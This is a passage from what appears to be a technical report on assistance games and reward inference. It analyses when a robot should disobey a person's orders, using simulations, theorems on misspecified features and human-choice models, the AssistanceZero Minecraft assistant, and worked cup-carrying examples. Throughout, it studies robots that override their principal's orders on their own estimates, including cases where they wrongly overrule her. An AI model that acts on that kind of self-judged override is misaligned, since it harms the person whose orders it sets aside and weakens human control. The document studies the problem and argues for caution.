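A noisier person eventually gains more from the robot's autonomy, but her orders are also worse evidence of what she wants. In the cup example, raising β from 2 to 4 raises the limit of A from 0.38 to 0.44. Milli and colleagues simulated people with β between 1 and 10 and found that A converged to a higher value for the noisier ones, but more slowly. They assume that she keeps giving orders the same way no matter how often the robot ignores them. A real person might start to exaggerate, or give up, and the robot would then misread her.

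### Why the maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order

These limits don't determine how the robot behaves early on, when it has seen few orders. A posterior-mean robot may disobey its first order because of its prior. Suppose its model has one feature, whose weight is either +1 or −1, and the prior gives +1 a probability of 95%. The person, with β = 2, can choose an option where the feature is 1 or one where it is 0, and she orders the second. That order has a probability of 62% if the weight is −1 and 38% if it is +1, so the probability of −1 rises from 5% to only 8%. The mean weight is still 0.84, and the robot disobeys. A maximum-likelihood robot would obey, because it uses no prior and estimates the weight as −1.

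Milli and colleagues prove in general that, for a noisily rational person, if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow her first order, so would the maximum-likelihood robot with the same features. Suppose some weights θ* make the ordered action best. Multiplying θ* by ever larger numbers keeps her ranking of the actions the same but strengthens her preferences, so the probability that she would give this order approaches 1. The maximum-likelihood weights make the order at least as probable as any of these multiples do, so its probability is above 50% and no other action is as probable. For a noisily rational person, the most probable action is also the best one under those weights, so the robot obeys.

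Strictly speaking, the maximum does not exist, because larger weights always fit a single order slightly better. Milli and colleagues therefore cap the length of θ at a very large number. The required cap depends on how narrowly the ordered action outscores the alternatives.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" treats this early obedience as giving people the benefit of the doubt, and as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood to the posterior mean, even though the posterior mean is optimal when the model is right. The paper also shows that a wrong value of β, the person's assumed rationality, doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, and it uses that robot's obedience to first orders to test for missing features. But the theorem compares only robots that share a set of features. If the model omits the reason for a person's order, there may be no weights that make the ordered action best,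 and then every robot with that model disobeys.

### Simulations with too few and too many features

Milli and colleagues then gave the maximum-likelihood robot the wrong number of features. In their simulations, the person cared about ten features, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each round offered ten actions, whose features came from the same distribution, and she gave noisily rational orders with β = 2. The robot's model had between 1 and 20 features. Models with fewer than ten lacked some she cared about, while those with more than ten had all of them plus some irrelevant ones.

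A robot with missing features was less obedient than it would have been with the right model, and its A could be negative, in which case she would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. A robot with extra features was more obedient than with the right model, and its A stayed positive. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how these effects changed over time:

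| | At the start | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Too disobedient, loses reward | Too disobedient, loses reward | Still overrules her by mistake |
| Extra features | No effect | Too obedient, misses mistakes it could correct | Loss has disappeared |

Hadfield-Menell calls the robot with extra features "ineffective, but aligned". More orders eventually fix its problem, because it can learn to give the irrelevant features zero weight. Further orders don't help a robot whose model is missing a feature.

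### Only corners can win

Geometry explains the difference at the start. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action's features are the average of the other two, so its reward is the average of theirs whatever the weights θ are. It can tie with them but never beat both, so no estimate of θ will make the robot prefer it, even if the person orders it. Milli and colleagues call an order *undominated* if some weights make it the best action, and prove that a robot acting on an estimate of θ can follow only undominated orders.

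If each action is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its features, the undominated orders are exactly the corners of the points' *convex hull*, the tightest surface without dents that encloses them all. This is because a set of weights defines a direction, and the best action is the point farthest in that direction. The farthest point in any direction is a corner, and every corner is the farthest point in some direction. Any other point is a weighted average of corners, like the middle action in the example.

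When a model omits a feature, it flattens this cloud of points by one dimension, much as a shadow flattens a solid object. A point that was a corner can end up in the interior of the shadow. With one feature the ten actions lie along a line, and only the two at the ends are corners. For more features, Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices*, give a formula for the average number of corners when the points are normally distributed, as they are in the simulations. For ten actions it gives:

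| Features in the model | Average number of corners out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 9.5 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Ten points in nine dimensions form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, and each of the ten points is a corner. The exceptions are special arrangements, such as three points in a line, which have zero probability when the points are drawn at random.

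The correct model has ten features, so it can accommodate any first order. Extra features can't improve on that, so they make no difference at the start. A robot whose model has one feature can follow only two of the ten possible orders. The human tends to order actions she likes, so she gives those two orders slightly more often than chance, but the robot still refuses most of her orders.

The table also shows that a serious omission can easily go unnoticed. A robot that has only four of the ten features she cares about can follow about 95% of first orders. It begins to disobey only when it has to reconcile several orders. If some of those orders depended on the omitted features, no single set of weights will fit them all well. The robot's maximum-likelihood estimate is then a compromise, and the robot treats the orders that don't fit as mistakes.

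Extra features make it easier to find one set of weights that fits all of the human's orders. Each order among ten actions implies nine comparisons, since the ordered action should beat each of the others. With generic features, some weights will satisfy all the comparisons as long as there are no more comparisons than features. Ten features are therefore always enough for the first order, and twenty for the first two. When there are more comparisons than features, a perfect fit is not guaranteed, but each additional feature makes it easier. While a perfect fit exists, the maximum-likelihood robot obeys every order, including the mistaken ones. This overfitting to the human's orders makes the robot more obedient than it should be.

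### The cup with one feature

When the robot's model contains only time, its response to the ordered detour depends on which weights the designer allows. With only two paths, one is the fastest and the other is the slowest, so if the weight on time can take either sign, the robot can follow the order by concluding that she likes slow paths. At β = 2 she continues to order the detour 62% of the time, and the robot keeps that conclusion and earns the same A of 0.38 as a robot with the right features. But the conclusion is false, and if the robot later carries a cup across an empty room, where every path has the same clearance, it will take the slowest one.

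A careful designer might rule out that conclusion in advance, since hardly anyone wants a cup to arrive late. If the weight on time has to be negative, the robot takes the direct path every time. Its obedience rate falls to 38%, since it now agrees with her only when she errs, and A falls to −0.62. (If the designer also allows a weight of exactly zero, maximum likelihood chooses zero, and the robot's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.) The restriction is reasonable as a claim about time, but it makes the robot perform worse because time was the only feature through which the model could represent her concern about the cup.

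With a third path, the robot can fail even if the designer restricts nothing. Suppose it could also take a wide loop, which is slower than the detour and no farther from her body:

| | Direct path | Ordered detour | Wide loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Clearance from the body | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| True reward | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The detour now takes longer than the direct path but less time than the loop. If she dislikes spending time, the direct path is best, and if she likes it, the loop is best. When she orders the detour, the weight on time that best fits her order is a mild dislike, about −0.23β, so the robot takes the direct path. Repeating the order a hundred times wouldn't change this, because the best-fitting weight would stay the same.

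At β = 2, she orders the detour 51% of the time, the direct path 31% and the loop 19%. A robot that models only time settles on the direct path, with an obedience rate of 31% and an A of −0.32. When its model also includes clearance, the three paths are the corners of a triangle, and the robot settles on the detour, with an obedience rate of 51% and an A of 0.68.

### How many missing features it takes

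Hadfield-Menell describes pairing a person with a robot that lacks features as dysfunctional. But a robot can lack several features and still serve the person better than a blindly obedient robot would. The simulation's assumptions are simple enough that one can calculate where A changes sign in the long run.

Given her weights, the rewards of the ten actions are independent normal draws with mean zero. Their standard deviation is the length of the weight vector, which averages 3.08 for ten standard normal weights. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a robot that always picked the best action would earn 1.54 × 3.08, or about 4.75 per round. By numerical integration, a person with β = 2 earns about 3.32 per round from her own orders. Autonomy can therefore add at most about 1.4 per round.

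A robot that has only some of the features eventually learns the right relative weights for those. The omitted features are independent of the visible ones, so they add noise to the human's orders but don't bias the estimate. The robot then picks the best action according to the visible features, and the omitted ones contribute zero reward on average. Its expected reward is 1.54 times the average length of the visible part of the weight vector.

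| True features in the model | Robot's long-run reward | Long-run A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 2.46 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.27 | about 0 |
| 7 | 3.93 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 4.49 | +1.2 |
| 10 | 4.75 | +1.4 |

With half of the features missing, the robot does about as well as it would by following the person's noisy orders. With one or two missing, it still sometimes overrules her wrongly, but on average it gains more by correcting her mistakes than it loses by making its own. The break-even point depends on how reliable she is. If she were perfectly rational, her orders would earn 4.75, and a single missing feature would make A negative.

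These results don't show that it is safe to leave out a few features. The loss from omitting any one feature is modest in the table because the simulated features are all equally important on average. The loss would be much larger if the missing feature were critical to safety, such as whether the robot spills hot coffee on a person.

### Is it enough to add features?

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. The simulations support this as long as the model has all the true features as well as the extra ones. The robot learns more slowly and misses some correctable mistakes, but it loses nothing in the long run.

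A designer who adds features, however, doesn't know whether the missing one is among them. Suppose the model has nine of the ten true features and ten irrelevant ones. With 19 features, it can fit any first two orders, so the robot is very obedient early on. As orders accumulate, the robot learns that the irrelevant features don't matter and gives them weights near zero. It then behaves like a robot with only the nine true features. The irrelevant features can't replace the missing one, but they delay the effects of its absence, which may be useful if someone uses that time to find it.

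The simulation also draws every feature independently, but real features are rarely independent. If the person always sits beside her laptop, distance from the laptop and distance from her body rise and fall together, so the robot can't learn from her orders which of the two she cares about, however many she gives. This matters only when she sits away from the laptop.

Independence between features also matters when some are missing from the robot's model. In the simulation, a robot that ignores a feature leaves it to chance. But the features a person cares about often compete for the same resources, so a robot that pursues some of them will sacrifice the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harm from giving a system an objective that covers only part of what a person values. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation sets out the argument for attributes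 the person always wants more of, when there is a limit on how much of them can be achieved together. As long as an attribute outside the objective is above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one inside the objective. If the optimisation settles anywhere, every attribute outside the objective will be at its minimum.

One of the dissertation's examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The attributes share a fixed budget, but the objective includes only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens if the objective includes any other pair. Hadfield-Menell compares this to the point from economics that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because the reward draws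 effort away from teaching that nobody can measure.

The cup example has the same structure, because the robot saves time by passing closer to her. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns a fixed objective, and a robot that keeps learning from orders can partly make up for a missing feature. The robot that concluded she liked slow paths did this, because slow paths happened to keep the cup away from her. Its false belief helped her as long as that remained true. The simulations use independent features, so they leave out both the tradeoff between time and distance, which can make an omission more harmful than the table suggests, and the way one feature can stand in for another, which can make it less harmful.

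### Larger assistance games

All these results on obedience come from proofs and simulations, with no human participants. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool and said the methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for truly advanced systems.

The largest test since then is *AssistanceZero*, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The building area is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Placing or removing a block earns 1 if it brings the structure closer to the player's goal and −1 if it moves the structure further away.

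With so many possible goals, learning is difficult even when the model is right. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped a simulated player. Most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build little or nothing, and even the best variant built only 7% of the house. *AssistanceZero* did better by predicting the goal with one part of its neural network and planning separately, with a search procedure that uses those predictions. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated player's own building actions from about 200 to 158. The part that predicts the goal also overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers had to add a penalty that kept new predictions close to earlier ones.

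The researchers also tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert scored 1.7, and the expert scored 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the first assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the surplus blocks, it treated the correction as evidence about the whole goal, inferred the right height and removed the other surplus blocks.

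The experiment doesn't measure how often the assistant overrules a player, or how much harm that does. It also doesn't test omitted features, because the assistant predicts the type of block in every cell, so its model can represent any house a player might want, including houses it never saw in training. A player might also care about something other than the finished structure, such as building the roof herself. The reward doesn't account for that, so an assistant that finished the roof for her would still receive the full reward.

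*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also makes the usual assumption that both players know the prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* notes that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, even when the players share a reward. Enlarging the model to guard against omissions makes this computation even harder.

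## How errors about human choice distort inferred preferences

A robot can model every feature a person cares about and still misjudge how much each one matters to her, because it infers those weights using assumptions about how she chooses. If the assumptions leave out one of her habits, the robot will mistake the habit for a preference. Some errors of this kind don't change the robot's actions, while others can make it infer the opposite of what she wants.

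### A wrong noise level

The mildest error is a wrong value of β. It doesn't change what a maximum-likelihood robot does, because the robot can infer only the ratio θ/β from the human's orders. A robot that assumes twice the true β estimates weights twice as large, and the best action stays the same. Milli and colleagues suggest this may explain why the method Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers works well in practice, since that method amounts to fixing β at 1.

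The posterior-mean robot lacks this protection, because its prior doesn't scale with the weights. The earlier robot was 95% sure that a feature's weight was +1 rather than −1 before a person with β = 2 ordered the option without the feature. With the right β, it raises the probability of −1 to only 8% and disobeys. If it assumed β = 0.25, it would treat her order as deliberate, raise the probability to 74%, and obey. If instead the person had β = 0.25 and the robot assumed β = 2, it would dismiss her order as noise even though she errs only about 2% of the time.

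Even for a maximum-likelihood robot, the scale of the weights matters when the robot compares them with something outside the person's choices, such as the delay caused by asking her. A robot that has doubled all its weights also doubles its estimate of the benefit of asking, so it may accept a delay that harms her more than asking helps. Scale also matters if the robot itself chooses noisily, as the learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. There the possible loss from a wrong noise level grows with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error allows a quarter of the loss that a 20% error does.

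### Habits that look like preferences

Some human errors are systematic. Suppose the cup-carrying robot now has both time and clearance in its model. It is given that each unit of time leaves her 1 unit worse off, and has to learn only w, the value of a unit of clearance. The true w is 1, and with β = 2 the formula gives a 62% chance that she will order the detour. But when she is busy she tends to name the most obvious path, so she actually orders the detour only 45% of the time. The robot's model doesn't include this habit, so it settles on w = 0.3, the weight at which the formula gives 45%. It then rates the direct path 0.4 above the detour and overrules her whenever she orders the detour, leaving her 1 unit worse off each time.

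Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much an error in the choice model can distort the inferred preferences. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each choice she might make, they take the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability the model gives it at her true weights. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the choice's true probability. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree, and it is 0.061 in the cup example.

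Their hopeful result is a limit on the error in the weights:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true choices ‖ modelled choices)]

Here θ* denotes the true weights and θ̃ the maximum-likelihood estimate. The left side averages over the sets of choices the robot might observe, and the right side over the situations the person faces. The result requires a unique θ* that best fits her choices under the true account of her behaviour. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the weights, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This condition usually seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is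 below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

For the cup, c is about 0.235 as long as w lies between 0 and 1, so 2/c is about 8.5. The bound then allows a squared error of 0.52, and the actual error is 0.49. Even a divergence of 0.061 is enough to reverse the robot's decision, and the bound correctly allows for that. The bound is looser for a noisier person, because erratic choices carry less information about her weights. Doubling β cuts c to about a quarter of its value and makes the bound about four times as loose.

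Hong and colleagues also apply the theorem to particular biases, including a wrong *discount rate*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. They prove that the divergence is at most a fixed multiple of the error in this rate, so the error in the weights must vanish as the assumed rate approaches the true one. However, the multiple can be very large. One of their test environments has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. If the person's rate were 0.97, the formula would limit the divergence to 500, which rules nothing out when the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4.

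Without strong log-concavity, a tiny error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred preference weights. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions. For any choice model the robot uses and any finite set of actions it observes, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, yet whose weights the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in its estimate exceeds half of the largest value that the range of weights allows.

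In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, sets whether she prefers low or high numbers. The robot sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But people with θ near 0 have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1 as the robot's model predicts. If that interval is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a number in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the model's divergence from her actual behavior is only about 0.01. Yet the quirk makes θ near 0 by far the best explanation of the robot's one observation, so its estimate is wrong by the whole range. The proof depends on the quirk being exactly at the number the robot happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

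Hong and colleagues tested more ordinary biases in 2022. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person moved towards a goal of unknown reward, passing lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The person either underestimated how often moves go wrong or discounted the future too heavily. In the video game Lunar Lander, the robot had to infer the landing pad's position by watching pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model of the pilot was changed in steps from near-perfect to more like this imitation. In every test, a smaller divergence between the robot's model and the person's actual behaviour went with a smaller error in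 the inferred reward.

These tests are encouraging but easy in one respect, because the robot has to infer only a single number in each. So it can't mistake one feature for another, or explain the same behaviour by two different combinations of rewards.

Later theoretical results are less encouraging for the case of the pilot who is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one does almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover the reward function itself, because for any method there is some learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. The learner's behaviour eventually reveals which action is best, but it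 need not reveal how much better that action is, which a robot needs to know to weigh the gain from an override against the risk of being wrong. If the learner instead settles into noisily rational choice with a known β, the observer can recover the rewards from how often each action occurs, provided the sum of the rewards is fixed.

### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask for a stronger guarantee. Suppose the robot assumes that a model f describes how a person's reward function produces her behaviour, when the correct model is g. The robot observes the behaviour that g produces from her true reward function and looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if every reward function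 the robot could find lies within a distance ε of the true one. The definition also requires that any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour under f lie within ε of each other, that f be able to produce any behaviour that g produces, and that f and g differ.

To measure the distance between two reward functions, Skalse and Abate first remove from each whatever has no effect on how it ranks policies, a policy being a complete rule for how to behave. They then rescale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the two results. The distance is 0 when the reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. This measure is useful because, up to constant factors, it gives the worst loss that could follow from pursuing one reward function in place of the other.

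Skalse and Abate show that errors in the noisily rational model are tolerable exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts she would if her reward function were slightly different. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes an expert of this kind, such as someone slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. Up to constant factors, the loss from using the inferred reward is then the usual estimation error plus the loss caused by the expert's own mistakes, and no number of further demonstrations removes the second part.

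Skalse and Abate prove that a model of behaviour tolerates every error that changes the observed behaviour by at most δ if and only if any two reward functions more than ε apart produce behaviours more than δ apart. Otherwise, a small change could make the behaviour of one reward function look like that of the other. They also prove that no continuous model, including the noisily rational model, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ.

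People with opposite preferences can behave almost identically when the weights are small. At β = 1, a person who values a feature at +0.01 picks an option with one more unit of it 50.25% of the time, and a person who values it at −0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. Requiring the reward function to have some minimum size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from the parts that don't affect the ranking.

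A wrong discount rate creates a different difficulty, since here the behaviour can match perfectly. Suppose the robot can carry the cup straight to the table, which is worth 0, or go by way of the sink in two legs. The person gets 1 from the first leg, when the robot rinses the cup, and 0 from the second. Her discount rate is 0.90 but the robot assumes 0.91. Her choices show that the trip by the sink is worth 1 to her overall, so the robot looks for rewards that give 1 at its own rate:

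| | First leg | Second leg | Worth at 0.91 | Worth at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred, small rewards | 0.547 | 0.498 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Inferred, large rewards | −272 | 300 | 1 | −2 |

Both inferred versions fit her behaviour equally well at 0.91, but the version with large rewards ranks the two routes in the wrong order at her real discount rate.

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount rate can cause this problem in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the wrong rate is to the right one. If the offsetting rewards are large enough, two reward functions can be nearly opposite at one rate but indistinguishable at the other. Any third reward function must be at least half the full distance from one of them, and unless it expresses no preference at all, it will be nearly orthogonal to one of them or worse. So the standard models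 aren't ε-robust to a wrong discount rate for any ε below 0.5.

A wrong model of what actions do also distorts inferred preferences. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the floor is slippery, so a move to the right lands right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the robot's model treats every move as exact. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing exactly to the right and 0 for either diagonal, and another gives −3 for landing exactly to the right and 3 for either diagonal. On the slippery floor, a move to the right is worth 1 on average under both functions. In the robot's model, it is worth 3 under the first and −3 under the second.

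In the sink example, a robot that infers the large rewards and also plans at 0.91 still picks the right route, because its inference error cancels its planning error. The mistake does harm when circumstances change. If a queue adds one step between the two legs, the robot will value the trip by the sink at about −24, while its true worth is still 1. Watching her in that second situation would also expose the mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify an expert's reward function, but that result assumes a correct account of how the expert chooses.

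### How both results can hold

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate leads to a small error in the weights of the inferred reward function, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can leave the inferred function unrelated to the true one. Both are right, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between lists of weights. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be huge between two reward functions that rank everything the same way, such as a function and the same function multiplied by 100. It can also be tiny between two that rank everything in opposite orders, such as functions whose only weights are +0.01 and −0.01. A small error in the weights is therefore reassuring only if the weights are not small.

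Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of weights fits best. This excludes the sink example, where infinitely many pairs of rewards fit. They set ambiguity aside as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases violate the assumption, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold.

ε-robustness is a worst-case standard, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break it, even if nearly all others are harmless. In the sink example, a robot that prefers small rewards will choose 0.547 and 0.498 and misjudge the trip by half a percent. Skalse and Abate accept that the robot's answer is very probably close to the truth if the true reward function very probably belongs to some limited set, the robot looks for its answer in that set, and the model is ε-robust on it. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong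 models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors fall as the models improve.

So the negative theorems show that a nearly correct choice model is not enough on its own for a guarantee, but they don't imply that a typical robot will go badly wrong. Preferring small inferred rewards supplies the missing constraint when a cup is at stake. It is less safe for decisions such as studying or saving, where people accept a large loss now for a slightly larger benefit later. In those cases, the true rewards may be −272 followed by 300, and whether the plan is worth 1 or −2 depends on the second decimal of the discount rate.

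### Options she never considered

The robot also has to assume which options the person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues sort errors in this assumption into several classes and find that some do far more harm than others. In the worst case, the robot believes that the person picked the option with the lowest true reward of all those she had, so its estimate of her preferences shifts strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

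In the earlier example with three paths, this can happen even when the robot has the correct β and the right features. The direct path is worth −1 to the person, the detour 0 and the wide loop −2. If she doesn't know that the robot can take the detour, she chooses between the other two and, with β = 0.5, orders the direct path 88% of the time. Before her order, the robot assigns equal probability to a unit of clearance being worth 1 or 0 to her. She would prefer the direct path to the loop in either case, so her order should lower the probability that she cares about clearance only from 50% to 47%.

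A robot that assumes she considered all three paths will infer much more from the order, because under that assumption she would almost certainly have asked for the detour if she cared about clearance. Its estimate of the probability that she cares falls to 12% after one order and to about 0.2% after three, when it should be 41%. If she later learns about the detour and orders it, the robot will probably treat that order as a mistake.

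A machine can be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. This error is likely to grow as machines become more capable, because they will have more options that their users have never heard of. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who can't get the set of options right may be able to err deliberately towards the less harmful kinds of mistake.

### When an estimate is good enough to overrule an order

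With a bound on the error in the weights, the robot can follow the rule of overruling an order only if the estimated gain is larger than the possible error in that gain. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that error is at most the error in the weights times the distance between the feature lists of the ordered action and the robot's alternative.

In the cup example with the busy person, the direct path's advantage over the detour is 1 − 2w. The robot estimates that w is 0.3, which makes the advantage 0.4, so it may overrule her only if its estimate of w is off by less than 0.2. With a divergence of 0.061, Hong and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 0.72. The robot should therefore follow her order, which is the right choice in this example.

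To justify an override here, the divergence would have to be below about 0.005, which means the model predicts how often she orders the detour to within about five percentage points. Even that threshold is too lenient, because the bound limits the average squared error over many sets of observations, and the robot has only one set. To be 95% sure about the estimate from that set, the robot would need a divergence 20 times smaller, which means predicting her orders to within about one percentage point.

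The robot also can't find the divergence by checking how well its model fits. With w = 0.3 the model predicts that she will order the detour 45% of the time, which is exactly what she does. The divergence in the bound compares her choices with the model's predictions at her *true* weights, which the robot doesn't know, so someone has to test the choice model on tasks where her preferences are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* goes further and learns the connection between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming a fixed formula, even when the behaviour is far from optimal.

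Ordinary error bars don't help either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors from limited data and approximation, but only within its assumed model of choice. If that model is wrong, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. With enough orders, the robot in the cup example could report w = 0.3 with a very narrow margin of error.

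All these guarantees also assume that the model can represent the true reward function. Skalse and Abate state this condition and warn that a designer who narrows the set of reward functions to exclude implausible candidates may exclude the true one too. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner can't reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward is in the learner's class. If the robot's model contains only time, it has no w to estimate, and a bound on the error in the weight on time doesn't account for the harm of passing too close to her. Accounting for that harm would require a limit on how much the omitted feature could add to the difference between the two paths.

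## How large an omitted feature would have to be to reverse the decision

A robot cannot estimate the weight of a feature that its model lacks, but it can sometimes calculate how large that weight would have to be to make its own choice wrong. If the required weight is implausibly large, the robot can overrule the order with some confidence, and if it is modest, the robot should follow the order.

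### The break-even weight

Call the robot's preferred action r and the person's order o. Suppose that her true reward is θᵀφ + wψ, where ψ is an omitted feature and w is its weight, and that the robot has estimated θ as θ̂. The true gap between the two actions then splits into three parts:

R(r) − R(o) = θ̂ᵀ[φ(r) − φ(o)] − (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ[φ(r) − φ(o)] + w[ψ(r) − ψ(o)]

The first part is the modelled gap, the only part the robot can calculate. The second corrects for errors in the modelled weights. The third is the contribution of the omitted feature, or the sum of the contributions if the model omits several. This split and the worked figures for the cup below are original to this report and rely only on the linear reward.

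Overriding helps the person only if the total is positive. A cautious robot should therefore override only if the modelled gap is larger than the largest plausible combined loss from the other two parts. The bound from Hong and colleagues can limit the loss from the weights where its assumptions hold, but the omitted part needs a limit from another source.

In the cup example, the robot models only time, and its weight on time is correct. The direct path saves 1 unit of time, so the modelled gap is 1. The detour gives 2 more units of clearance, so if her weight on clearance is w, the omitted part is −2w and the true gap is 1 − 2w. The break-even weight is 0.5. Her true weight is 1, which makes the true gap −1, so the robot should defer. If the robot's weight on time could also be off by 0.2, the break-even weight would fall to 0.4.

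These weights depend on the unit of clearance, since halving the unit would halve the weight. The total value of the omitted part doesn't depend on that unit. To reverse the decision, it would have to be worth 1 to her, as much as the unit of time the robot hopes to save. A designer can ask whether anything outside the model might be worth that much, even without knowing what the model omits.

### How a modelled feature absorbs an omitted one

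A robot that learns the weight on time from data with no record of clearance will usually get that weight wrong too. Suppose the person gives each path a numerical score, and the robot fits a straight line to the scores using time alone. If her scores are θ × time + w × clearance, plus noise unrelated to time, the slope of the line is

cov(time, score) / var(time) = θ + w × cov(time, clearance) / var(time)

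The last term is the *omitted-variable bias*. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives the mnemonic "impact times its imbalance" for it. Here the impact is w, and the imbalance is the average difference in clearance between paths that differ by one unit of time.

In the earlier example with three paths, the times were 1, 2 and 4 and the clearances were 0, 2 and 2, which gives an imbalance of 4/7, or about 0.57. The robot therefore estimates the weight on time as −0.43 instead of −1, and concludes that she minds delay less than half as much as she does. If the imbalance were above 1, it would conclude that she likes slow paths.

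This error partly makes up for the missing feature. Write δ for the imbalance. Since θ̂ − θ = wδ, the last two parts of the true gap combine into

w × {[ψ(r) − ψ(o)] − δ[φ(r) − φ(o)]}

So the omitted feature does damage only as far as it departs from its usual relation to time. The robot prefers the direct path to both of the others, but the break-even weight depends heavily on which of them she ordered:

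| Her order | Modelled gap | Loss per unit of w | Break-even w | True gap at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Wide loop | 1.29 | 0.29 | 4.5 | +1 |

The robot should follow an order for the detour and overrule an order for the loop. The loop has about as much clearance as is usual for a path of its length, so the distorted weight on time already accounts for most of it. The detour has far more clearance than is usual for such a short path, and the weight on time can't represent the extra clearance.

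The substitution can also fail in a new room, where time and clearance may be related differently. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same failure in models that learn which AI responses people prefer. Strong correlations between the hidden features of responses can make these models overfit severely and generalise badly to new conditions. The paper recommends collecting data that varies those features one at a time. For the cup, this would mean asking about fast paths that stay clear of her and slow ones that pass close by, which someone would think to do only if they already suspected that clearance mattered.

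### When the data are choices

An omitted feature that is unrelated to time leaves the estimated weight on time unbiased when the data are numerical scores, but not when they are choices. Logistic regression is the statistical counterpart of the noisily rational model with two options, and Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* that omitted variables affect its estimates even when they are unrelated to the included variables.

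Suppose the direct path always saves 1 unit of time, and clearance adds 2 to the value of the detour in half of cases and 2 to the value of the direct path in the other half. With β = 1, the person orders the detour 73% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, or 39% overall. A robot that is given β but models only time fits the 39% with a time weight of −0.45, although the true weight is −1. Because it has no feature for clearance to explain why her orders vary, it underestimates how much she cares about time.

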